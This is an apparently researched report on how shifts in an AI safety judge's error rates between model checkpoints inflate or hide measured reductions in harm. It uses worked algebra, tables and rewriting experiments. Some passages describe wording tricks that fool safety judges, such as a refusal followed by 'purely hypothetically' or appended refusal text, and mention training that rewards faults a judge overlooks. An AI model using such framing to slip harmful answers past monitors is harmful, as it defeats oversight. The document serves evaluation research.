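# Before-and-after comparisons of safety training when the training changes the AI judge's accuracy

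## How a judge's error rates enter a before-and-after comparison

Safety training is further training meant to make a language model give fewer harmful answers, such as recipes for weapons or encouragement to a user who describes self-harm. The developer may show the model examples of good refusals, or let it answer many prompts and reward the answers that comply with a safety policy. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The obvious way to find out whether the training helped is to run the same prompts through checkpoints from before and after it and compare how often the answers are harmful.

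Having people read answers carefully is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge, which here means an AI model or classifier that reads another model's answer and labels it harmful or not. For example, OpenAI used graders built on language models to score answers when it compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it launched on October 3.

A before-and-after comparison uses the flag rate, the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. The developer wants to know the harm rate, the share of answers that are truly harmful under a stated definition. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warn that reported improvements may reflect judgment errors rather than better models. Safety training adds to this concern because it changes the wording, length and manner of refusing along with the content,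 and all of these may affect the judge's labels. Part of a measured fall in harm can therefore be an artifact, caused by a change in the judge's accuracy rather than a change in harm.

### The two error rates

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity (many papers write "recall") is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. One minus the specificity is the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. Measuring these rates requires a validation sample, which is a set of answers that have both the judge's label and an expert label, a careful human verdict used as the reference. Experts sometimes disagree with each other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports 89.3% agreement between two experts on 84 recorded runs of web-browsing agents. The algebra below still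 treats the expert label as the truth.

Youden's J combines both error rates into one number. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. A judge that flags everything therefore has J = 0, even though its sensitivity is 1.

Real judges vary widely on these measures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two candidate judges for detecting safety violations, one with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 (J = 0.61), the other with 0.57 and 0.92 (J = 0.49). *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports a much wider spread for judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Against human majority labels on 596 answers, a purpose-built classifier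 had a sensitivity of 0.974, while three small general-purpose language models had sensitivities of 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06, so the weakest missed about 94% of the harmful answers.

### From harm rate to flag rate

Write h for the harm rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false positive rate. Harmful answers make up a share h of all answers, and the judge flags a share s of them. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − h, and the judge flags a share f of those. The flag rate p is the sum:

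p = s·h + f·(1 − h)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship, which long predates language models. Solving it for h gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which computes the harm rate from the flag rate when s and f are known.

Collecting the terms in h gives p = f + (s − f)·h, a straight line that equals f when no answer is harmful and has slope s − f, which is J. If the judge has the same s and f on two checkpoints with different harm rates, f cancels in the subtraction, and the measured difference is J times the true difference. Collot and colleagues call the judge a linear filter for this reason. Their judge with J = 0.61 would measure a true 10-point fall in harm as a fall of 6.1 points. This error is fairly benign because, as long as J is positive, the measured change has the right direction and the developer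 understates the gain.

This all assumes that s and f are the same at both checkpoints, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. When error rates differ between the groups being compared, here the two checkpoints, statisticians call it differential misclassification. Error rates that are the same in both groups bias the measured difference toward zero, whereas differential errors can bias it in either direction. Li traces the distinction to work by Bross in 1954 and by Copeland and colleagues in 1977.

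### Splitting the measured drop

Let the subscript 0 mark the checkpoint before training and 1 the checkpoint after it. Using the straight-line form for each flag rate,

p₀ − p₁ = f₀ + J₀h₀ − f₁ − J₁h₁

Adding and subtracting J₀h₁, then replacing each J with s − f and sorting the terms, gives

p₀ − p₁ = (s₀ − f₀)(h₀ − h₁) + [(s₀ − s₁)h₁ + (f₀ − f₁)(1 − h₁)]

The first term is the real change in harm, scaled down by the judge's J before training. The term in square brackets is the artifact. It contains no difference in harm rates, and it is zero if s and f don't change. A loss of sensitivity is weighted by the share of answers that are still harmful after training, and a change in the false positive rate is weighted by the share that are harmless, which is usually much larger.

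In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the harm rate before training is 0.20, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Training lowers the harm rate to 0.15. It also makes the remaining harmful answers harder to recognise, which lowers the judge's sensitivity to 0.60, and makes the harmless answers more clearly harmless, which lowers its false positive rate to 0.04.

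| Answers per 1,000 prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 150 |
| Harmful, and the judge flags them | 180 | 90 |
| Harmful, and the judge misses them | 20 | 60 |
| Truly harmless | 800 | 850 |
| Harmless, but the judge flags them | 80 | 34 |
| All flagged answers | 260 | 124 |

The flag rate falls by 52%, from 0.26 to 0.124, while the harm rate falls by only 25%. Of the 13.6-point drop in the flag rate, the real change in harm contributes 0.80 × 0.05 = 4.0 points. The other 9.6 points come from changes in the judge's accuracy, with 4.5 due to lost sensitivity and 5.1 to the lower false positive rate. Fewer false positives are an improvement in the judge, but because the improvement happens between the two measurements, it inflates the apparent gain, as the loss of sensitivity does. The number of harmful answers the judge misses also triples.

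Looking at each checkpoint separately gives the same result. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates rates below f/(f + 1 − s) and understates rates above it. Before training, this threshold is 0.50, and the flag rate of 26% overstates the harm rate by 6 points. After training, the threshold is about 0.09, and the flag rate of 12.4% is 2.6 points too low. These two errors add up to 8.6 points, the difference between the measured drop (13.6) and the true one (5.0). The artifact is one point larger than this difference because the shrinkage by J removes one point of the real change from the measured drop.

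(The split is not unique. Weighting the change in harm by the judge's J after training, and the changes in error rates by the old harm rate, gives 2.8 points of real change and 10.8 of artifact. The version above corresponds to a natural question, namely what the flag rate would have been if the judge had kept its old error rates. The answer is 22%. Li writes the split in this form too.)

An artifact can also hide progress. Suppose training from the same checkpoint cuts the harm rate from 0.20 to 0.05, while the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Perhaps the model now writes long, careful answers about dangerous subjects, and the judge flags harmless answers because of their subject. The flag rate after training is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.235, which is only 2.5 points lower than before, although the harm rate fell by 15 points. If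 the judge's error rates had not changed, the flag rate would have fallen by 12.0 points, but the rise in false positives offsets 9.5 of them. A team with this result might well abandon a method that had removed three quarters of the harm.

The measured change has the wrong sign only if the artifact is opposite in sign to the real change and larger than J₀ times its size. Small real changes are therefore the most vulnerable to this error, and most real changes late in a model's development are probably small.

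### How large the effect is in practice

The argument so far shows only what could happen. Some of the most detailed measurements come from outside safety. Li studied judges that read a coding agent's patch and decide whether it fixes a software issue, and compared their verdicts with the results of the project's own tests. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of related public agent versions. In 32 of these 60 comparisons, differences in the judge's error rates between versions had a statistically detectable effect on the measured change. A simulated judge whose errors did not depend on the version reached the same threshold in about 1% of comparisons. The false positive rate of one judge, GPT-6 Sol, ranged from 2% to 69% depending on which of 35 agents had written the patches. In one pair, the solve rate changed by −0.4 points according to the tests, but by +8.0 and +9.6 points according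 to two of the judges.

The effect on decisions was smaller than those numbers suggest. The judge and the tests led to different conclusions about an upgrade in 11 of the 60 comparisons, no more than with Li's simulated judge, and the judge never turned a significant improvement into a significant decline or the reverse. Coding agents are not safety-trained checkpoints, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to safety training. But in both settings, a judge's error rates can change a lot between versions of the system it evaluates, even when the judge and its instructions are frozen.

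Outright reversals do occur in comparisons between different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but its raw score from the judge was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's.

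### Equal accuracy is no safeguard

Equal overall accuracy on both checkpoints does not make the comparison valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which exactly half of the attacks on each of two AI systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The expected attack success rates, meaning the share of answers to adversarial prompts that the judge flags, are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60.

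Working backwards from these scores gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 for one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. J is 0.60 for both, so a matching J does not make the comparison reliable either. The systems differ only in how the judge's mistakes divide between misses and false alarms.

The 1,000-prompt example has the same problem. After training, the judge's overall accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.6%, and its precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, rises from 69% to 73%. A reviewer who reread only the flagged answers would conclude that the judge was doing slightly better than before, and would never see the 60 harmful answers it had passed.

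Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. Fiedler asks for the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on each model, plus the difference in J with a confidence interval. In Fiedler's view, the interval must include zero before we can assume the judge is stable, but that alone isn't enough to justify the assumption. The scores of 0.46 and 0.60 seem to justify this caution.

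### What is particular to checkpoints

Much of the work on judge error compares different models. Comparing two closely related checkpoints of one model is easier in one respect, because both checkpoints answer every prompt and the developer can follow the change prompt by prompt. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compares versions with an exact paired McNemar test. The test sets aside the prompts on which both versions get the same label and checks whether label changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than expected by chance. Fiedler likewise advises keeping the pairs together when computing confidence intervals.

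Pairing removes noise from the choice of prompts, but not the artifact caused by the change in the judge's accuracy. A label that changes from harmful to harmless counts the same whether the answer became harmless or its harm only became harder to recognise. With enough paired prompts, the interval in the 1,000-prompt example would narrow around 13.6 points and exclude the true 5.0.

Pairing also does not ensure that the judge faces the same difficulty both times. Li distinguishes between a judge that treats the new version's answers differently on the same task and one that treats each task as before but sees a new mix of successes and failures. The second case could arise in safety training if the training removes blatant harm first. The remaining harmful answers would then cluster on prompts where harm is subtle, and the judge's sensitivity would fall even though it handles each prompt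 as before. Both effects are inside the square bracket in the formula.

A disadvantage of before-and-after comparisons is that the training being tested itself changes the judge's error rates. When two companies' models are compared, differences in judge error are mostly incidental effects of each company's style. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe behaviour that two judges frequently mistook for harm, an error that was rare on other models. They also suspect that judge error varies with the length of an answer. Safety training routinely changes both style and length. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gave identical prompts to a range of fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning changed how they responded as well as how readily they refused. Some models complied outright, some opened with a refusal and then complied, and others derailed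 or failed to follow the task's format. A judge that relies on the opening words could easily mistake an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies for a real refusal.

The judge may also have helped to train the model, which can reward the model for faults the judge overlooks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the same Opus model supplied the reward during tuning and judged the test afterwards, and the paper acknowledges that its checks do not remove the possible bias. Several judges ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but agreement about the order does not establish the size of a drop.

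### Judge error and a changed definition of harm

The formulas assume that the same judge, with the same instructions, scores both checkpoints. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and tried twelve versions of its instructions, and the harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the models tested, most of the variation came from rewording alone, with the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged. A developer who rewords the judge's prompt between two checkpoints can therefore change the flag rate by many points without any training.

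A change in the definition of harm can look the same on a chart as a change in the judge's accuracy, but it is a separate problem. A harm rate has meaning only relative to a definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two problems by positing an "oracle" criterion, which can be thought of as an expert ruling on whether an answer violates the stated policy, and treating the judge as an imperfect stand-in for it. If the policy changes between two checkpoints, h₀ and h₁ are rates of different things. Even with a perfect judge, the measured harm rate would change for a model that had stayed the same, and estimating s or f would not help. Both checkpoints' answers need to be relabeled under a single definition.

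Definitions can change between reports. For example, OpenAI merged its "harassment" and "hate" categories into one evaluation in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reports older models' scores alongside the new ones. Scoring old and new models under one policy keeps the definition the same but does not address judge error.

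A before-and-after comparison can also be ambiguous because harm was never clearly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "harmful" prompts about political activities, taken from an earlier jailbreak study, with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for two. A judge that flags every compliant answer is correct if harm means complying with any prompt on the list, but it produces false positives if harm means violating the policy. If safety training then teaches the model to decline all ten, the flag rate drops to zero. For the two innocuous prompts, that drop is a real reduction in harm under the first definition and an artifact of the judge's errors under the second.

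## Experiments that change an answer's style and keep its content

Several teams have separated the effects of wording and content on a judge. They took answers with known labels, changed only the wording, and gave both versions to the judge. If both versions are equally harmful, any change in the judge's labels comes from the wording.

### One hundred answers in three styles

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges: ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, and the classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They drew 100 answers, half of them harmful by majority vote of three people, from a public set of responses to jailbreak attempts. Another model, Mistral Nemo, was told to rewrite every answer three times, as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story, while keeping the original's meaning, keywords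 and information. In one case, a list of ways for terrorists to infiltrate a government agency became a story about a soft-spoken stranger who claims to have forgotten a password.

The experiment works only if the rewritten answers are as harmful as the originals, so a human annotator relabeled the rewritten answers. The new labels matched the original ones for 100% of the bulleted lists, 99% of the news versions and 100% of the stories. The judges' labels were less consistent. Each cell below gives the false negative rate (one minus the sensitivity), then the false positive rate.

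| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |

The largest change is the rise of 0.24 in the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate on stories. With only 50 harmful answers, this means that it missed 18 instead of 6. That is still too many to put down to chance: whichever individual answers moved, a paired test gives a p-value below 0.03. Llama Guard's false positive rate rose by 0.06 on stories, but this is a matter of three harmless answers, and even if no label moved the other way the p-value would be 0.25. (For WildGuard, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.12 in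 false negatives, while its table implies 0.10.)

When answers were written as stories, three of the judges flagged fewer of both kinds, possibly because the literary tone made all of them look safer. Bullet points, which are much closer to chatbots' normal style, slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Few developers would train a model to write its refusals or compliant answers as stories, so the figure of 0.24 is better evidence of how much a change of style can affect a judge than of how much it usually does.

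### A false reduction at a constant harm rate of 20%

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts both before and after training, and training changes only its style. By the flag-rate formula, a loss of 0.24 in the judge's sensitivity lowers the flag rate by 0.24 × 0.20, or 4.8 percentage points. If the judge has no false positives and starts with the HarmBench classifier's original sensitivity of 0.88, the flag rate would fall from 17.6% to 12.8%. The developer would then report a 27% reduction in harmful answers, even though the model gives as many as before.

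The actual HarmBench classifier does worse than this, because its false positive rate also fell on stories, from 0.22 to 0.14. Harmless answers make up 80% of the total, so this removes another 6.4 points. The same calculation for all four judges gives:

| Judge | Flag rate, original style | Flag rate, story style | Apparent change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 35.2% | 24.0% | −32% |
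| ShieldGemma | 18.0% | 9.2% | −49% |
| WildGuard | 29.2% | 22.4% | −23% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.8% | 34.0% | +18% |

These numbers are uncertain because they come from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, and the Llama Guard row in particular may be noise. But the false reductions are as large as many real ones. For example, a developer who used ShieldGemma would wrongly conclude that the training had halved the harm.

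Bullet points raised the HarmBench classifier's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.85, mainly by reducing false positives. If the share of harmful answers stayed at 20%, this change would lower the classifier's flag rate from 35.2% to 30.0%. That apparent drop in harm is slightly larger than the one the lost sensitivity alone produces on stories. A judge that becomes more accurate can therefore also exaggerate the gain from safety training, although the measured change in accuracy again comes from only a few answers.

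### Apologies, and why a preference is not a sensitivity

Safety-trained models often apologise when they refuse, so a judge may come to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 general-purpose language models from five families. They took 4,606 answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics, added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of each, and left the rest unchanged. They showed each model both versions and asked which was safer. The right response is that they are equally safe.

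Most judges chose the apologetic copy more often than the original. For GPT-4 Turbo, the copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points (the paper's text rounds this to "up to 98%"). The margin was 76 points for GPT-4o mini and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus chose the two versions almost equally often, while the smaller Command R favored the original by 49 points.

The 98% preference can't be compared with the 0.24 loss in sensitivity. For example, a judge might give each answer a danger score from 0 to 100 and lower the score by one point if the answer contains an apology. It would then pick the apologetic answer every time it chose between two otherwise identical ones. But if it labeled answers one at a time and flagged every score above 50, the apology would change the label only for answers that would otherwise score between 50 and 51, so its sensitivity might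 hardly change. Sensitivity is also measured only on harmful answers, whereas the pairs in this test included harmless ones.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's second test supports this reading. They paired answers from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The apology decided far fewer cases when the answers differed in substance. The shift was 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo, the largest of any judge, and 12 with GPT-4o mini.

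*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted answers with plain prose in pairs. In a small sample of pairs with identical content, four of its five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Newer judges do respond to formatting, but because the study measured general quality rather than safety, it doesn't show how many harmful answers they would miss.

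Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less sensitive to added phrases. This matters for any validation study. If 80% of the safe answers in the sample contain an apology, a judge can score well by detecting apologies, and nobody will notice until training changes how the model apologises.

### Refusal wording and single labels

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how often a judge's label for a single answer changes, which is what a before-and-after comparison needs. They added fixed sentences before or after 600 answers, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, and tested eight judges. The original text stayed byte-for-byte identical, so no rewriting model could have softened the harm. They also had each judge label the same text repeatedly to measure how often its labels differed.

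When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the most damaging addition was an opening that refuses the request and then continues "purely hypothetically". It turned 19.9% of the judge's correct harmful labels into harmless ones, compared with a self-disagreement rate of 0.5%. The judge's sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.78, counting the two labels that changed from harmless to harmful. If every harmful answer opened this way and the harm rate stayed at 20%, the flag rate would fall by 3.7 percentage points. Taking the majority of three judgments barely helped, because the judge made mostly the same mistakes each time.

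The same words affected other judges very differently. The opening flipped 8.3% of correct harmful labels for Llama Guard 4 and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A sentence presenting the answer as material for a university course flipped more of Llama Guard 4's correct harmful labels, 12.3%. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier from OpenAI, no addition had an effect larger than the model's own noise.

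An added refusal may not count as style, because it makes a claim about the answer, even if the claim is false. Zhou and colleagues therefore report separately on additions that only change the tone, such as disclaimers and ethical reflections. These flipped just 2.1% of correct labels for GPT-4o mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. More cautious wording does not always make an answer look safer to a judge. When a moralising sentence was added at the end, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful answers that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before.

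The judge's instructions also made a large difference. GPT-4o mini's original prompt already included the rule that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable content, cut the flips from 19.9% to 1.7%. A developer can apparently remove much of this problem just by changing the judge's prompt, as long as both checkpoints are scored with the new one.

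Applying any of these rates to another model would be risky. GPT-4o mini's flip rate reached 39% on answers from Vicuna 13B but was 8% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rate also varied by subject, with no flips among 17 answers about malware and 46% among those about disinformation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with prose than with code. Their judges were small or mid-sized models, and the answers came from much older ones. Frontier models may well do better.

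Refusal wording can also affect the false positive rate. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports that a safety classifier scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98, where 1 is safest, but scored another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41, which counts as unsafe. If training replaced the first sentence with the second, this classifier would start marking the model's safe refusals as unsafe.

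Ordinary paraphrasing seems to rarely change a classifier's verdict from safe to unsafe. Across six classifiers, Pinneri and Louizos found that fewer than 1% of answers with confidently safe scores had any paraphrase that was scored unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of answers with confidently unsafe scores had a paraphrase that was scored safe, but this probably exaggerates the classifiers' instability. A single flip among several paraphrases was enough to count, and the small language model that wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning may have toned some of them down.

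The Claude 2.1 case from Chouldechova and colleagues also concerns false positives. Two quite different judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, both misclassified the model's safe behaviour, so agreement between them did not guard against the error. Unlike the rewriting experiments, this case covers only one model's natural answers and does not compare them with versions in another style.

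### Length

The evidence on length is weaker than it appears. Chouldechova and colleagues are suspicious of length because measured attack success falls as the target model produces more text. Adding words to the end of a harmful answer should not make it harmless, unless a later disclaimer counts as cancelling what came before.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) varied how many tokens (word fragments) the model could generate and found that attack success rates changed by up to 30%. It measured success by substring matching, which searches an answer for set phrases such as those typical of refusals. A longer answer has more room for such a phrase, which would explain why measured success fell as answers got longer. This measurement error does depend on length, but it is weak evidence about judges that read the whole answer. Mazeika and colleagues built their own classifier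 partly to avoid the problem.

The effect of extra words on AI judges seems to depend on what those words are. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model make answers longer without changing their meaning, win rates between models changed by at most 2 points. In the test with two copies, most judges that had a preference favored the shorter one.

Eiras and colleagues found much larger effects when they appended a long refusal, full of remarks about safety and ethics, to the end of each answer. WildGuard stopped flagging anything, so its sensitivity dropped from 0.98 to zero. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate doubled to 0.24, and rose to 0.94 when the appended text was much longer. ShieldGemma, however, became better at catching harm. The team designed these additions as attacks on the judge, and a model would rarely write a complete harmful answer followed by several paragraphs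 of refusal. A milder version, in which a model complies and then adds a long warning, seems more plausible.

Long harmless answers can be prone to false positives. A detector that checks the text repeatedly while a model is still writing, such as *TRACE* (2026), has more chances to cross its alarm threshold in a longer answer. *TRACE* reports that, on one test set, most of its own false positives and most of a rival method's were on the longest fifth of harmless answers. Longer answers may also deal with more sensitive subjects, so length may not be the cause.

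In at least one safety-training study, length made no visible difference to the judge's scores. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models to explain why a request is harmful instead of repeating a stock refusal. Refusals grew from 17 to 71 words on average, but both kinds received the same average harm score, 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team also tested short refusals against similar ones padded with empty text, and the judge gave both the safest rating.

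More training studies should include a check like this one, but it covers only refusals. Almost all of them already had the best possible score, so padding could improve few of the scores. The check doesn't test whether length hides harm in answers that comply, which is the question that matters for sensitivity.

### A four-way rewriting test

A developer can adapt these experiments to test a particular training run. The developer collects the old and new checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, rewrites each checkpoint's answers in the other's style, and has the same judge label all four sets of answers. The developer needs some expert labels to check the rewriting, but none to estimate the effect of style.

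For a hypothetical example, let the harm rate fall from 20% to 15%, and let the judge have the HarmBench classifier's error rates for original answers in the old style and for stories in the new one. The flag rates would be:

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 35.2% | 24.0% |
| New answers | 31.9% | 21.5% |

The usual comparison, between the top left and bottom right cells, shows a drop of 13.7 points. Reading across a row changes only the style, which accounts for 11.2 points with the old answers and 10.4 with the new ones. Reading down a column changes only the content, which accounts for 3.3 points in the old style and 2.5 in the new, so most of the apparent gain is an artifact of the change in style.

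The bottom left cell estimates the flag rate an unchanged judge would have given after training. The drop to that cell is 3.3 points, which is the true drop of 5 points multiplied by the judge's J of 0.66. Correcting for this shrinkage requires expert labels.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for bias with a related swap. It weakens a superficial feature in the better of two answers and adds the same feature to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. In the four-way test, the style instead comes from an actual training run, and the judge labels each answer separately.

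The test depends on the rewriter leaving each answer as harmful as it was. A safety-trained rewriter may drop a dangerous step or refuse to rewrite the answer at all, and the fall in the flag rate would then look like an effect of style. People should compare a sample of rewritten answers with the originals without knowing the judge's labels. The sample must be reasonably large, because even if none of 50 harmful answers becomes harmless, the true rate could still be about 6%. Yes-or-no labels can also miss a loss of detail that leaves an answer harmful but less useful to an attacker.

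The rewriter must also imitate the trained style well. An instruction such as "be more cautious" may lead it to exaggerate the style and miss small habits of the real checkpoint that nobody thought to describe. Giving the rewriter many real answers from the target checkpoint should help. The developer can then ask people, or train a classifier, to tell imitations from real answers on prompts where both checkpoints say much the same thing. If they can do this easily, the estimated effect of style may be too small or too large.

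A rewriter that preserves an answer's content can still make changes nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem for reward models, which score answers during training. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change was requested, so comparing originals with rewrites also measured the effect of fixing typos. Their solution is to rewrite twice. In the four-way test, the developer would rewrite each old answer in the new style, rewrite the result back into the old style, and compare these two rewrites instead of using the original. The developer would do the same with each new answer, rewriting it in the old style and then back into the new one. Because both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter, the effects of its unrequested changes should largely cancel out.

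Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the style. A judge that gives yes-or-no labels will often violate the second condition, since a corrected typo can change the label only for answers close to the threshold. The second rewrite can also remove harmful content that the first one kept. Double rewriting is probably best used as a check on single rewriting, and the result deserves more trust if the two agree.

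The four-way test depends on separating style from content, which isn't always possible. A refusal cannot be rewritten in the style of a compliant answer and remain a refusal, and answers from a model trained to engage with a request without complying pose the same problem. The test also misses changes in judge error that are unrelated to style, such as when the judge misses a larger share of the harm because only subtle harm remains. Restoring the old wording does not make that harm easier to detect, so the test would count the resulting drop in flags as a change in content, and therefore as real progress.

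## Checkpoints whose answers become incoherent

The four-way rewriting test only works on answers that have some content to preserve. After some kinds of training, a model produces answers with almost no content, such as a single letter, a loop of repeated words or a string of nonsense. Most people would call these answers useless but harmless. Judges are built to tell coherent refusals from coherent harmful answers, and they often flag the incoherent ones as harmful.

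### One-letter answers to safety questions

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, National Research Council Canada, 2026) provides a detailed example, though it studies how safety changes when developers train a model for a task rather than for safety. The team trained each of four chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3) on five harmless datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8k (school mathematics problems), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

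The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The team tried four settings, combining two matrix sizes with two choices of which layers to adapt. Each of the 80 runs lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, which gives 400 checkpoints.

The models then answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark sets. The main judge was Llama Guard 3 8B. For some comparisons the team also used the evaluator released with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests. This evaluator decides whether an answer complies with the request. The team measured coherence by perplexity under GPT-2, a small, old language model. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts a text, and it is usually higher for nonsense than for ordinary prose.

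Every answer in ARC's training data is a single letter, and every answer in BoolQ's is "True" or "False". Models tuned on these datasets became more accurate on the tasks, but they also overfitted to the format and began to answer safety prompts the same way. These answers were probably unlike anything in Llama Guard's own training data, and it labelled many of the one-character ones unsafe. When a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, a Llama 8B checkpoint tuned on BoolQ answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled this unsafe.

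Across the Qwen 4B checkpoints, the average flag rate rose with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard flagged outputs as unsafe when the checkpoints merely lacked capability. The trend alone would not establish this, because the least coherent checkpoints were also trained on different data from the rest. The team's reading of the outputs is better evidence. They did not collect expert labels, however, so the study shows that the error occurs but not how often.

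The flag rates give some idea of how large this effect could be. Llama Guard flagged 6.8% of the original Qwen 8B's answers and 35.8% of its answers after training on ARC. If all the later answers were harmless, the judge's false positive rate on them was 36%, and if some were harmful, it was probably lower. After training on BoolQ, though, the flag rate was only 7.1%, and Qwen 4B's fell from 27.0% to 5.2%. These checkpoints may have been more coherent, or Llama Guard may treat "True" and "False" differently from a stray letter. Either way, a developer could not correct for incoherence by subtracting a fixed amount.

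The mechanism also applies to safety training because the judge receives only the text. A meaningless answer is equally unfamiliar to the judge whether it comes from too many multiple-choice questions or from a safety method that scrambles harmful output. False flags made harmless training look dangerous in the Canadian study, but after safety training they would hide a real gain in safety.

### The apparent benefit of SafeLoRA

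False flags can also exaggerate the benefit of a safety method if the method makes answers coherent again. The Canadian team tested SafeLoRA, which tries to keep task training from eroding safety. It treats the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training as a "safety" direction. After task training, it projects the weight changes onto that direction wherever they depart too far from it.

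The table gives Llama Guard's flag rates for the most accurate checkpoint of each kind. Before any task training, the rates were 27.0% for Qwen 4B and 6.8% for Qwen 8B.

| Training task | Qwen 4B, LoRA | Qwen 4B, SafeLoRA | Qwen 8B, LoRA | Qwen 8B, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 8.5% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science10k | 14.2% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| ARC | 48.7% | 5.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% |
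| BoolQ | 5.2% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% |

On ARC, the task that teaches models to answer with a single letter, SafeLoRA seems to remove 88% of the 4B model's harmful answers, a drop of 43 points. On the other three tasks its largest reduction is about 6 points, and for the 8B model the flag rate rises on two of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that SafeLoRA reduced incoherence in the Llama models tuned on ARC and BoolQ. If it did the same for Qwen, much of the 43-point drop comes from false positives that disappeared when the answers became readable, which helps users but doesn't reduce harm.

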